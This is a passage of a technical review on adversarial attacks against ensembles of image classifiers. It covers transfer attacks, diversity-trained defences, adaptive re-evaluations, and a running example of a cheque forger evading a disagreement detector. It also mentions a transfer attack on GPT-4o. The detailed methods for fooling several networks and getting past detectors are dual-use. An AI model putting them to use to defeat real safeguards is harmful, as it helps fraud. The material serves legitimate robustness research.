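Changes of 23 to 30 levels are much larger than most in this literature, and transfer seems to depend on their size. When Liu and colleagues changed images by only one or two levels, they always fooled the network they attacked, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly.

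An ensemble that measures disagreement has another advantage when the attacker accepts any wrong label, because the members it fools often choose different wrong labels. For adversarial images made on VGG-16, two networks that were both wrong gave the same label in 13% to 40% of cases. That is a high rate given 999 possible wrong labels, but in the other 60% to 87% of cases the labels differed, which would tend to raise the disagreement score.

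### Why separate networks share mistakes

The oldest explanation for why one attack fools several models is that separately trained models have similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview, illustrates this with two linear classifiers trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s. Their weights look much alike, so changing an input in the direction of the first model's weights also shifts the second's output.

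An attack on one model can affect another even if their weights match only loosely. Suppose all the weights have the same magnitude, and the two models' weights have the same sign for 60% of the 784 pixels. An FGSM step made on the first model then moves the second model's output 20% as far as it would if all the signs matched, because the other 40% of pixels push the output the wrong way. This is still 5.6 times the typical effect of a random change of the same size.

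Liu and colleagues found that this explanation fails for large networks. The gradients of their five networks were nearly orthogonal, with cosines close to zero, so they were clearly not copies of one another. A small cosine can still matter, however, because two random directions among 150,528 colour values typically have a cosine of only 0.003.

Even if the networks' gradients are orthogonal, fooling them all does not require a very large perturbation. Suppose each of $m$ networks changes its answer once the image moves a distance $d$ along its gradient. If the gradients are orthogonal and the networks are roughly linear over this range, moving $d$ along every gradient takes a total length of $d\sqrt m$. Fooling five networks then takes a perturbation 2.2 times as long as fooling one, and fooling eleven takes one 3.3 times as long. He and colleagues needed at most 1.8 times the length for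 eleven, which suggests that the specialists' gradients were partly aligned.

Liu and colleagues mapped how five networks label images near a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded each network's label for every point on this plane. The regions with the correct label had very similar boundaries in all five networks. Along the gradient, the three ResNets all gave "orange" as their first wrong label. Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside the correct region. An attack that ends in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why the smallest changes transfer so badly to other networks.

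A second map, for an attack on four networks, showed the region where each network returned the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The held-out network also had a region like this, which was much smaller but had nearly the same centre. Attacking several networks at once pushes an image towards the middle of their common region, where another network is more likely to return the same label. However, the maps come from a single photograph, and they show that the boundaries coincide but not why.

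One reason may be that the networks learn the same features. Suppose a faint pattern of grey levels often accompanies an 8 in the bank's training scans. People don't notice it, but any network that uses it becomes more accurate, so all five may learn it. A forger who adds the pattern to a 3 gives every network real evidence for an 8. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) suggests that transfer occurs because adversarial changes carry information about the target class. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), makes the stronger claim that transfer would be impossible between models that had learned different features.

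The networks don't need to process these features in the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. The first is $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ internal numbers. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$ for some invertible matrix $Q$, so that the two changes cancel. Any altered image therefore affects both networks equally. But if the attacker changes the internal numbers directly, the change that most affects the first network has an effect on the second that depends on $Q$. For a random rotation, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt H$, or about 0.04 for 512 numbers.

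The experiment used ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, much like the members of a deep ensemble. Changes to the images transferred between networks with little or no loss of success, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not. Ensemble members can therefore make the same mistakes even when their internals are very different. The perturbation budgets were large, though, from 0.25 to 1 per input value.

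### Bounds from gradients and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) turns part of this into theorems about two models, $F$ and $G$. The theorems use $\overline S$, the highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients at any input, and the smoothness constant $\beta$. Between two inputs at distance $r$, the gradient of either model's loss changes by at most $\beta r$, so a small $\beta$ means a smooth model. For an attack with an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ that aims at label $t$, the probability that both models are right on the original image and return $t$ on the altered one satisfies

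$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \le\ \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on ordinary data, $B$ is the largest gradient magnitude, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives label $t$ before the attack. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. If the gradients are orthogonal, even the best compromise direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of them.

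With $\xi_F+\xi_G=0.1$, $\ell_{\min}=5$, $\varepsilon B=2.4$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.1$, the bound is 100% for identical gradients, so it rules out nothing. For orthogonal gradients it falls to 12%, but if the models are less smooth and $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 0.7, it rises to 49%. The boundaries of two rough models can lie close together everywhere even when their gradients are orthogonal at almost every point, which could be how the networks of Liu and colleagues share mistakes. In the paper's tests, an ensemble trained only to have orthogonal gradients classified no MNIST images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1.

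A matching lower bound has the form $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline S}$, where $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the gradients. The bound rises as the gradients become more alike, but its value is not very informative. The constant $C$ includes the worst case over all inputs for each model separately, so the bound is zero or less even for two identical models, between which every attack transfers.

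The upper bound also depends on the extreme values $\overline S$ and $\ell_{\min}$. A single input at which the two gradients coincide makes $\overline S$ equal to 1. If the inputs include ordinary images of class $t$, $\ell_{\min}$ is close to zero and the condition on the denominator fails. The theorems show which properties matter, but nobody could use them to certify a trained ensemble.

### More source models

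Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat transfer like generalisation in machine learning. A network trained on more examples does better on new ones, and an image made against more networks should do better against a new network. They measure transfer by the average loss over all the networks that a training procedure might produce. With squared loss, it splits into two parts:

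$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)$$

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Diversity is the disagreement between the networks, which this measure treats as helping the attacker. That suits an attacker who wants a high average loss, but not one who must pass a disagreement detector. Suppose the correct output is $+1$. If two networks both return $-1$, the average loss is 4 and the variance is zero. If they return $-3$ and $+1$, the average loss is 8 and the variance is 4, although one network is right. An attacker who must pass the detector would prefer the first case.

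In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the conflict was small because the variance was only about a tenth of the loss. On MNIST and on images of clothing, the variance rose during the first steps of an attack and later fell. An attacker who keeps searching after the first success may therefore also lower the disagreement, as the overshooting attack on dropout did. However, Yao and colleagues measured the variance of the correct class's score, which can be low even when the networks choose different wrong labels.

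They also prove a bound on the gap between the image that an attacker finds with $N$ networks and the best possible one. For fully connected networks it has the form

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big(a+b\sqrt{\ln(c\,H/\delta)}\Big),$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $a$ grows with the size of the networks' weights, $b$ with the largest possible loss, and $H$ with the statistical dependence between the source networks. If each added network multiplies $H$ by a constant, the second term stops shrinking, so near-copies may add little. To test the theory, the researchers trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 of them at a time against a separate ResNet-18. Success rose with the number of networks on all three datasets.

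A different team went further. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 public image classifiers as sources. They allowed a change of at most 8 brightness levels per colour value and asked for a particular wrong label. On target networks outside the source set, the success rate roughly followed

$$\text{success}=\alpha\log T+C,$$

where $T$ is the number of source networks, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Success cannot exceed 100%, so the rule must break down at some point. The added patterns also came to look more like the target object as $T$ grew, which supports the idea that transfer works through shared features.

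When the researchers simply combined the networks' gradients, the gradients increasingly cancelled and the search stalled. Orthogonal gradients would be expected to do this, because the average of 30 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 0.18 times as long as each of them. Search methods that reduce the variation between gradients avoided the problem, and the logarithmic rule appeared only with these methods.

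The same team attacked the commercial models of 2024, using 12 public image encoders as sources and a budget of 16 levels. GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object when describing 99% of the altered images if the object was a cat, but only 52% if it was a car.

These results come from networks with many different designs and training sets. Gupta and colleagues tested networks that differed only in their seeds and found no visible benefit from using seven sources instead of one. Both results can hold if networks trained by one procedure are so alike that a single one represents the rest. A forger who knows how the bank trained its deep ensemble and has similar data may therefore need to train only one or two networks to attack five unseen ones. The theory also fits deep ensembles better than it fits the experiments with public classifiers, because it assumes that sources and targets come from the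 same distribution.

### Where transfer fails

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the type of target. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a standard attack built using four source networks succeeded 78% to 79% of the time against two convolutional networks, but only 30% to 34% of the time against two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Against four defended systems, the rate was 28% to 42%.

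Using a bigger source network, or fooling the source more thoroughly, does not always help an attack transfer to other networks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), images made on the small ResNet-18 fooled several targets, including ResNet-50, more often than images made on ResNet-101. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared attack methods on two networks with the same design but different starting weights, and found signs that the methods that best fool the source transfer worst. An attack can overfit to its source, much as a network can overfit to its training data.

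Averages also don't show what happens to a particular image. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici concluded in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given image will fool an unseen model. This matters when failed attempts are risky for the attacker. A forger whose images succeed half the time can expect the rest to go to the clerk or fail in some other way, and a few strange cheques may be enough to start an investigation.

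### Choosing each member's answer

In a transfer attack, the attacker leaves the other networks' answers to chance. *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning* (Megyeri, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Szeged, instead studies attackers who can see every network and choose each one's answer. In one experiment, eight networks differed only in the strength of their regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The attack had to fool one network while the other seven remained correct. In each round, it computed one step that would fool the chosen network and another that would restore the correct answer in the rest, then took the longer of the two.

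The attack worked on every CIFAR-10 image that all eight networks had originally classified correctly. On MNIST, it failed on 0.2% to 3.5% of such images for the smallest networks and on none for the larger ones. The changes to the images were about as small as those that fool a single network. An attacker can therefore make even nearly identical networks disagree.

A second experiment used six ImageNet networks and assigned a wrong label to each. For network $i$, let $w_i$ be the unit direction that most quickly raises its assigned label relative to its current answer, and let $g_i$ be the estimated distance to the boundary between the two. The attacker looks for a short change $r$ with

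$$w_i\cdot r\ \ge\ g_i\qquad\text{for }i=1,\dots,6 .$$

These are six conditions on 150,528 colour values, so many combinations of values usually satisfy them all. Because the networks are not linear, Megyeri recalculates the directions after every step. One version of the algorithm always selects the network furthest from its assigned label and steps towards that label.

The thesis tests four patterns of labels:

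- **Consistent:** all the networks must return the same wrong label, and the attacker may use whichever label is easiest.
- **Random:** each network gets its own random wrong label.
- **Reverse:** all must return the label that they jointly consider least likely.
- **Diverse:** each network gets an unlikely label, chosen so that the required changes point in directions as different as possible.

Every attack succeeded, with an average change of less than 1% of the pixel range. In one example, the networks labeled a single altered photograph of a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, as a bison, a balloon, a pole, an acorn, a washbasin and a custard apple. The test used only 52 to 74 photographs per set of networks.

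The consistent pattern needed smaller changes than the random and reverse patterns. The reverse pattern also makes all the networks agree, so the larger changes seem to come from forcing an implausible label rather than from agreement or disagreement. A forger who only wants all five cheque readers to accept the same wrong digit, whichever it is, has the easiest of these tasks.

An attacker who wants to overload the clerk can instead make the networks disagree. If four of the five networks assign probability 1 to a 3 and the fifth assigns probability 1 to an 8, the mutual information is 0.50 nats, far more than ordinary scans produce. Megyeri's attack stops as soon as the labels match the pattern. Some networks may still be almost undecided at that point, so the disagreement score may be low. To be sure of setting off the detector, or of getting past one that also measures total entropy,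 the attacker has to continue until the networks are confident.

Attacking three networks of different designs required somewhat larger changes to the input than attacking three of the same family, and attacking all six together required the largest. Megyeri had expected the same-family networks to be harder to attack, because it should be difficult to make similar networks return unrelated labels.

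## Ensembles trained or built so that members fail differently

Networks that learn the same task from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Several research groups have therefore changed the training or the architecture so that when an altered image fools one member, the others still classify it correctly or give different wrong labels. If this worked for the bank's five cheque readers, their outputs would differ on a forged scan, and the clerk would see the disagreement.

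The designers usually supported their claims by showing that attacks failed, but in most of these cases a better search later found images that fooled the ensemble.

### Disagreement on noisy images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together to be accurate on ordinary images and to disagree on slightly noisy copies of them. If $p_n(x)$ is member $n$'s list of class probabilities and $\tilde x$ is the noisy copy, the loss for $N$ members is

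$$J=-\frac1N\sum_{n}\ln p_n(y\mid x)+\frac{2\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<m}p_n(\tilde x)\cdot p_m(\tilde x).$$

The dot product is close to 1 when two members are confident of the same label and close to 0 when they are confident of different ones. Members are therefore penalized even when they agree on the right label, such as when both classify a slightly noisy 3 as a 3. Bagnall and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the networks to have different decision boundaries.

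Their detector uses ranks instead of probabilities. Each member gives rank 0 to its most likely label, 1 to the next and so on. The detector adds up each label's ranks across the members and takes the smallest total as the disagreement score. On CIFAR-10 it rejects images that score above 5. This threshold is lenient, because an image passes even if all five members rank the same label second. The detector rejected 4.6% of ordinary images, but also 39.2% of images with harmless random noise.

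The detector caught 68.1% of the CIFAR-10 images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacker could see all the weights but did not try to evade the detector, and only raised the sum of the members' logits for a wrong label. The ensemble classified only 6.3% of the accepted images correctly, so about 30% of the attacked images were misclassified and accepted. That share was slightly higher, at 35%, for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. DeepFool's average $L_2$ change was 0.03, compared with 2.3 for Carlini–Wagner.

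Bagnall and colleagues also describe a static attack that nearly defeated the detector. With the Carlini–Wagner margin $\kappa$ set to 250, the attack lowered accuracy to 9.6%, and the detector caught only 7.0% of the images. They gave this result little weight because the average change to the images, 3.3, was very high.

The adaptive attack raised both the classification loss and the agreement between members. It was tested only with FGSM and iterated FGSM. On CIFAR-10, adding the agreement term to iterated FGSM lowered the detection rate from 48.8% to 27.1%, but it also raised accuracy from 8.0% to 26.4%. About half of the images were misclassified and accepted in both cases, so the attacker gained little.

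This is probably because members can satisfy the agreement term by agreeing on the right label. PGD+ avoids this by changing the label first, and the attacks on dropout and on the specialist committee avoid it by aiming every member at a chosen wrong label. Bagnall and colleagues tried neither approach, so the 68.1% does not measure how well the detector would do against an attacker who used either.

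### Different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, let the members agree on the right label but train them to differ in the probabilities they assign to the wrong ones. If each member assigns its second-highest probability for an image of a 3 to a different digit, an attack that changes one member's answer to an 8 might not do the same to the rest.

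For $K$ members with probabilities $F^1,\dots,F^K$ and average $\bar F$, the training loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\ln F^k_y\;-\;\alpha H(\bar F)\;-\;\beta\ln\det\big(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\big).$$

Each column of $\tilde M$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. The determinant is the square of the volume that these columns span. For two members, it equals $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their columns. It is 0 if both members put all their wrong-label probability on 8, and 1 if one puts it all on 8 and the other puts it all on 5.

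The volume term cannot work without the entropy term. Pang and colleagues prove that if $\alpha=0$, the best solution gives the right label a probability of 1, which leaves no probability to spread over the wrong ones. With $\alpha>0$, the optimal probability of the right label satisfies

$$\frac1{F_y}=\frac{\alpha}{K}\ln\frac{F_y(L-1)}{1-F_y},$$

where $L$ is the number of classes. For three members, ten classes and the paper's value of $\alpha=2$, this gives $F_y\approx0.59$. In the ideal solution each member spreads the other 41% evenly over three wrong labels, and no two members use the same three.

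This makes mutual information a poor warning signal. In the ideal solution, it is 0.45 nats for an ordinary training image, higher than the 0.33 nats in the first section's example, where one of three members contradicts the other two. Pang and colleagues propose the determinant as a detection score instead, but the attacks they list for this test do not target the determinant.

They reported that three small networks trained this way kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, compared with 23.4% for an ensemble with ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

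Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested this ensemble and twelve other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They saw nothing in the new loss that should mask gradients, and suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, original settings | 48% |
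| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Second attack, repeated | 0% |

The original tests used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. PGD starts from a random point, and a pixel that starts at its lower limit would need twenty such steps to reach its upper limit. This may also explain why iterated FGSM often did better than PGD in those tests, which Tramèr and colleagues found odd. Iterated FGSM starts from the unaltered image, so ten steps are just enough to reach either limit.

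Unlike PGD, the second attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Pang and colleagues had tested many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD that also ran for ten steps, so they were likely to fail on the same images.

### A different question for each network

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits arrive wrong. Verma and Swami applied this idea to classifiers in 2019. Each class has a codeword of $M$ bits, and network $i$ learns to predict only bit $i$. One network might have to separate the digits 0, 3, 4, 7 and 9 from the rest, and another the digits 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The system returns the class whose codeword $A_j$ is closest to the networks' outputs:

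$$f(x)=\arg\min_j\big\|\sigma(Z(x))-A_j\big\|_2,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose each of 16 networks predicts one bit of a codeword, and the codewords for the digits 3 and 8 differ in eight bits. If the networks are confident, an attacker who wants a 3 to be classified as an 8 has to flip at least five of those eight bits. Each network learns a different task, so the designers hoped that attacks would not transfer between them.

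Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about eight brightness levels, and almost 40% with a budget of 0.5. The second figure made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then be right on more than 10% of the images if the ten classes are equally common, so the search must have missed many adversarial images. Verma and Swami had concluded the opposite from the same results, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

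The gradients were going wrong in the code for the loss, which applied the sigmoid $\sigma$ to every network's output, took the logarithm, passed the results through a softmax, and took another logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17. The computed gradient is then zero, so a very confident network masks its gradient, much as defensive distillation does.

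Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm during the attack, and replaced the usual loss with the logit penalty from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, made five attempts per label, and counted a success if the image was misclassified at any step. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

They left open whether the system would be more robust if it rejected every input on which the bits did not all match one codeword. In the example above, the forger would have to change all eight differing bits and leave the other eight unchanged. This is harder, but He and colleagues fooled the specialist committee of 2017 on every image, even though it also required unanimity, from eleven networks. The rule would also make the system reject more ordinary inputs. If each of 16 networks independently got 1% of them wrong,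 the system would reject about 15%.

*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) revisited error-correcting output codes with a different architecture and additional training for diversity. Under adaptive attacks, these ensembles did better than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and adversarial training designed for the codes helped further. The idea may therefore have some value, even though the first version had almost none.

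EMPIR, a third design in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, takes a majority vote of three networks that store numbers at different precision. One uses full precision, and the other two use 2 or 4 bits for each weight and 2 for each activation (a value the network computes internally). EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities and lowered accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of that budget.

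Such designs may remain vulnerable even when their weights are hidden. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences, including those of Pang and colleagues and of Verma and Swami, against attackers who could only submit images and see the labels. The attackers used the defence to label training images, trained their own network on those labels, and attacked that network. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

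### One network as many classifiers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, build an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. Each copy has its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. They compare this to the small movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object.

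Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble consists of small linear classifiers, one for each of a network's internal layers. They found that when an attacked image is misclassified at the last layer, the middle layers usually still classify it correctly. Attacks on early or middle layers also had little effect on other layers. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment measured transfer between layers, not whether a single image could fool all of them.

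CrossMax, their rule for combining the classifiers, is meant to stop one very confident member from deciding the result. It has three steps:

1. Subtract each classifier's highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any classifier now gives it.
3. Score each class by the median of the resulting values, or by the third-highest value when the classifiers are layers of one network.

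In this example an attacker has taken over classifier C. Each pair of numbers refers to "3" and "8".

| Classifier | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2 | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| B | 5, 3 | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| C | 0, 20 | −20, 0 | −20, 0 |
| Combined | 3.7, 8.3 (mean) | | 0, −2 (median) |

The mean of the logits favours 8 because C is so confident, but CrossMax returns 3. With the median, a class that most classifiers put first can never lose, because its score is zero, the highest possible. The third-highest value gives less protection, because three layers that put the wrong class first are enough to give it a score of zero too, so they can force a tie.

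CrossMax can also misdirect a gradient search. Suppose all three classifiers label an unaltered 3 correctly, with logit leads of 4, 3 and 2 over "8". Their values for "8" are −4, −3 and −2 after step 1, and −2, −1 and 0 after step 2. The median is −1, which is the second classifier's step 1 value minus the third's, so the first classifier has no influence on it. An attacker who follows the gradient to raise the score of "8" therefore pushes the second classifier towards "8" and the third away from it, even though the third is the closest to making the mistake.

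Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks, none adversarially trained, and tested the ensemble with the randomised-model version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. At a budget of eight brightness levels, they reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%.

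These figures are uncertain even if no better attack exists. The CIFAR-10 result comes from 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points. For CIFAR-100, the same table gives an accuracy of 37% at the end of the search, lower than the reported 48%. The 48% was probably measured by running the finished images through the network again with fresh random noise, which can undo an attack that succeeded only by a small margin.

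The designers also tried leaving out or swapping the first two steps of CrossMax in an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. At a budget of four levels, accuracy under attack was 22% with both steps in the right order, 0% in the reverse order, and at most 4% with one step or neither. The order of these two subtractions matters so much that it may well be affecting the attack's search more than the networks' robustness, though the designers considered it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients.

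### The re-evaluation and its own error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, concluded that both the random noise and CrossMax mask gradients severely. They then attacked a demonstration version of the defence with standard adaptive techniques, refining the altered image over up to 20 rounds. They initially reported that accuracy under attack was close to zero.

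This figure was wrong. Fort (2025) tried to reproduce the attack, got inconsistent results and found an error in the code, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Within each round, PGD correctly limited the change to eight brightness levels, but the next round treated the altered image as the original and allowed another eight. The largest change in any pixel was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160 of 255 levels, enough to cover most of a picture with noise.

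The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and published corrected results in February 2025:

| | Before the adaptive attack | First report | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | near zero | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | near zero | 14% |

The correction restores some robustness, but far less than the designers claimed. Fort objects that the demonstration version was much weaker than the full design. He attacked a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a larger network, and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 within the proper budget. This result is for a different model, so it does not contradict the corrected 14%, but it is still less than half of the original 48%.

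Fort also argues that some of the remaining successful attacks should not count as model errors. He showed a lecture audience two altered photographs and a short list of possible labels. Most people labelled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the model did. Similarly, if an altered 3 looks like an 8 to the bank's clerk, the networks' reading of 8 should not count as an error. However, two photographs are weak evidence of how often this happens, and a short list of labels makes such mistakes easier.

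The episode also shows that attacks need checking as much as defences do. Measuring the difference between each finished image and its original would have been the simplest check.

### Picking one member at random

A designer can also let the system choose one member at random for each input, so that an attacker doesn't know which network will process it. This takes no more computation than running a single network. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a way to train such ensembles, in which the first network gets ordinary adversarial training and the second learns from images that fool the first.

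The usual attack on a randomised ensemble is PGD on the members' average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack can miss adversarial images even when the members are linear classifiers. Suppose an ensemble has two members, each chosen half the time, and the attacker can move the image an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.2. Moving it a distance of 1 in one direction fools the first member, and moving it a distance of 1 in a perpendicular direction fools the second.

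Moving the image 1.2 in the first direction fools the first classifier, so the system is wrong half the time. But the average loss grows fastest midway between the two directions. Moving the image 1.2 that way takes it only 0.85 in each of the original directions, and both classifiers are still right. Accuracy under this attack is therefore 100%, while the true worst case is 50%. If each logit falls by one for every unit of distance, the midway point has the highest average loss, so more steps or restarts will not help. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw signs of this in their experiments, where ten restarts made PGD slightly less effective.

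Their own attack, ARC, deals with the members one at a time, starting with the one that the system chooses most often. At each step it does the following for every member:

1. It approximates the member by a linear function and finds the nearest decision boundary.
2. It adds a move in that direction to the current change, just large enough to fool this member if the limit allows.
3. It shrinks or stretches the total change to fit the limit.
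4. It keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

For two-class linear members, ARC provably finds an adversarial change, if one exists, to any input that all the members classify correctly. There is no such proof for neural networks, but the experiments show a large difference. The table gives accuracy under attack for two networks trained by Pinot's method and one network with ordinary adversarial training. The attack budget was eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet.

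| | One network, PGD | Two networks, PGD | Two networks, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under PGD, the second network seemed to add roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, but under ARC it made the system worse. Always using the first network worked best in these tests.

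ARC does not directly threaten a disagreement detector. The attack gains from fooling any one member, but a detector that compared both classifiers in the linear example would detect their disagreement. The attacker would need a budget of at least $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ to fool both.

### What low transfer leaves open

Most of these designs aim to make attacks transfer less between members. Designers often measure transfer by attacking one member and testing the resulting images on the others, which can be misleading in two ways.

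Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, point out that one confidently wrong member can outweigh a correct one when the ensemble averages their predictions. Suppose an attack on an image of a 3 makes one of two networks give 8 a probability of 0.99, while the other gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. The attack has not transferred to the second network, but the average still gives 8 a probability of 0.695. A detector that requires the members to agree would catch this case.

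The other problem, which also affects detectors, is that an image made to fool one member may leave the others right even though a different image within the same budget would fool them all. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method designed to stop members from relying on the same fragile features. Each network still correctly classified about 87% of the images made to fool another. If these were the best images an attacker could make, a system that picks one of the three networks at random would be right on at least 58% of them.

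PGD on the average loss lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 43.4%, and Dbouk and Shanbhag lowered it to 14.9% with ARC. At 14.9%, the three networks together gave an average of about 0.45 correct answers per image, so at least 55% of the images fooled all three at once, although transfer between any two networks was low. The networks may have chosen different wrong labels, so a disagreement detector could still have flagged some of these images. But a design that relied on the three networks not failing together would have failed on most images.

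### Adversarial training of the members

Adversarial training reduces the number of images that fool each member. An attack such as PGD alters the training images, and the networks learn to give the altered versions their original labels. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of adversarially training ensembles, most of which also try to make the members differ. They attacked each ensemble with 20 steps of PGD and two related methods, and with the full AutoAttack, limiting changes to about eight brightness levels. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack.

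| Method | Aim besides adversarial training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (Pang and colleagues) | Different second choices | 84.2% | 36.1% | 15.8% |
| GAL | Gradients that point apart | 79.6% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| TRS | Different gradients and smooth models | 80.4% | 39.1% | 18.1% |
| DVERGE | Different fragile features | 85.4% | 44.3% | 18.9% |
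| CEAT (the new method) | More weight on disputed images | 85.7% | 51.8% | 27.7% |

Most of the robustness in the first row must come from adversarial training rather than from diversity. Without adversarial training, the ensemble of Pang and colleagues had an accuracy of 0% at a budget of 0.01, but with it the same method keeps 36% at three times that budget, against an attack that includes two versions of PGD and a black-box search.

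CEAT does not try to make members fail differently. When it trains one of three networks, it gives more weight to the altered images about which the other two disagree, because the third network's answer is likely to decide the result. The weight grows with the difference between the two networks' probabilities for the true label, $h_b$ and $h_c$:

$$e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|}.$$

With $\mu=5$, as in the table, the weight is 1 if the two agree and about 55 if one gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. This weight multiplies a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered images. A version with a smaller $\mu$ was more accurate on unaltered images (89.1%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (46.7%).

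These gains are more trustworthy than the earlier ones, because the ensembles average their members' probabilities and have no random noise or rounding to obstruct a gradient search. It is less clear how much the ensemble adds to adversarial training, because the comparison does not include a single adversarially trained network. Single networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained reached 46% to 52% under PGD with a similar budget, while CEAT reached 59%, but the networks and training settings may differ. The best models on the public leaderboard in 2024 did much better than CEAT.

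Li and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test detection. Their best ensemble still misclassified almost half of the altered CIFAR-10 images, and they do not report how often its three members agreed on the wrong label. Training that concentrates on disputed images might even make the members agree more often on the remaining mistakes. Testing this would require attacking the trained ensemble using an objective with a separate term for each member, as He and colleagues did with the specialists, and counting the wrong answers that a disagreement detector accepts.

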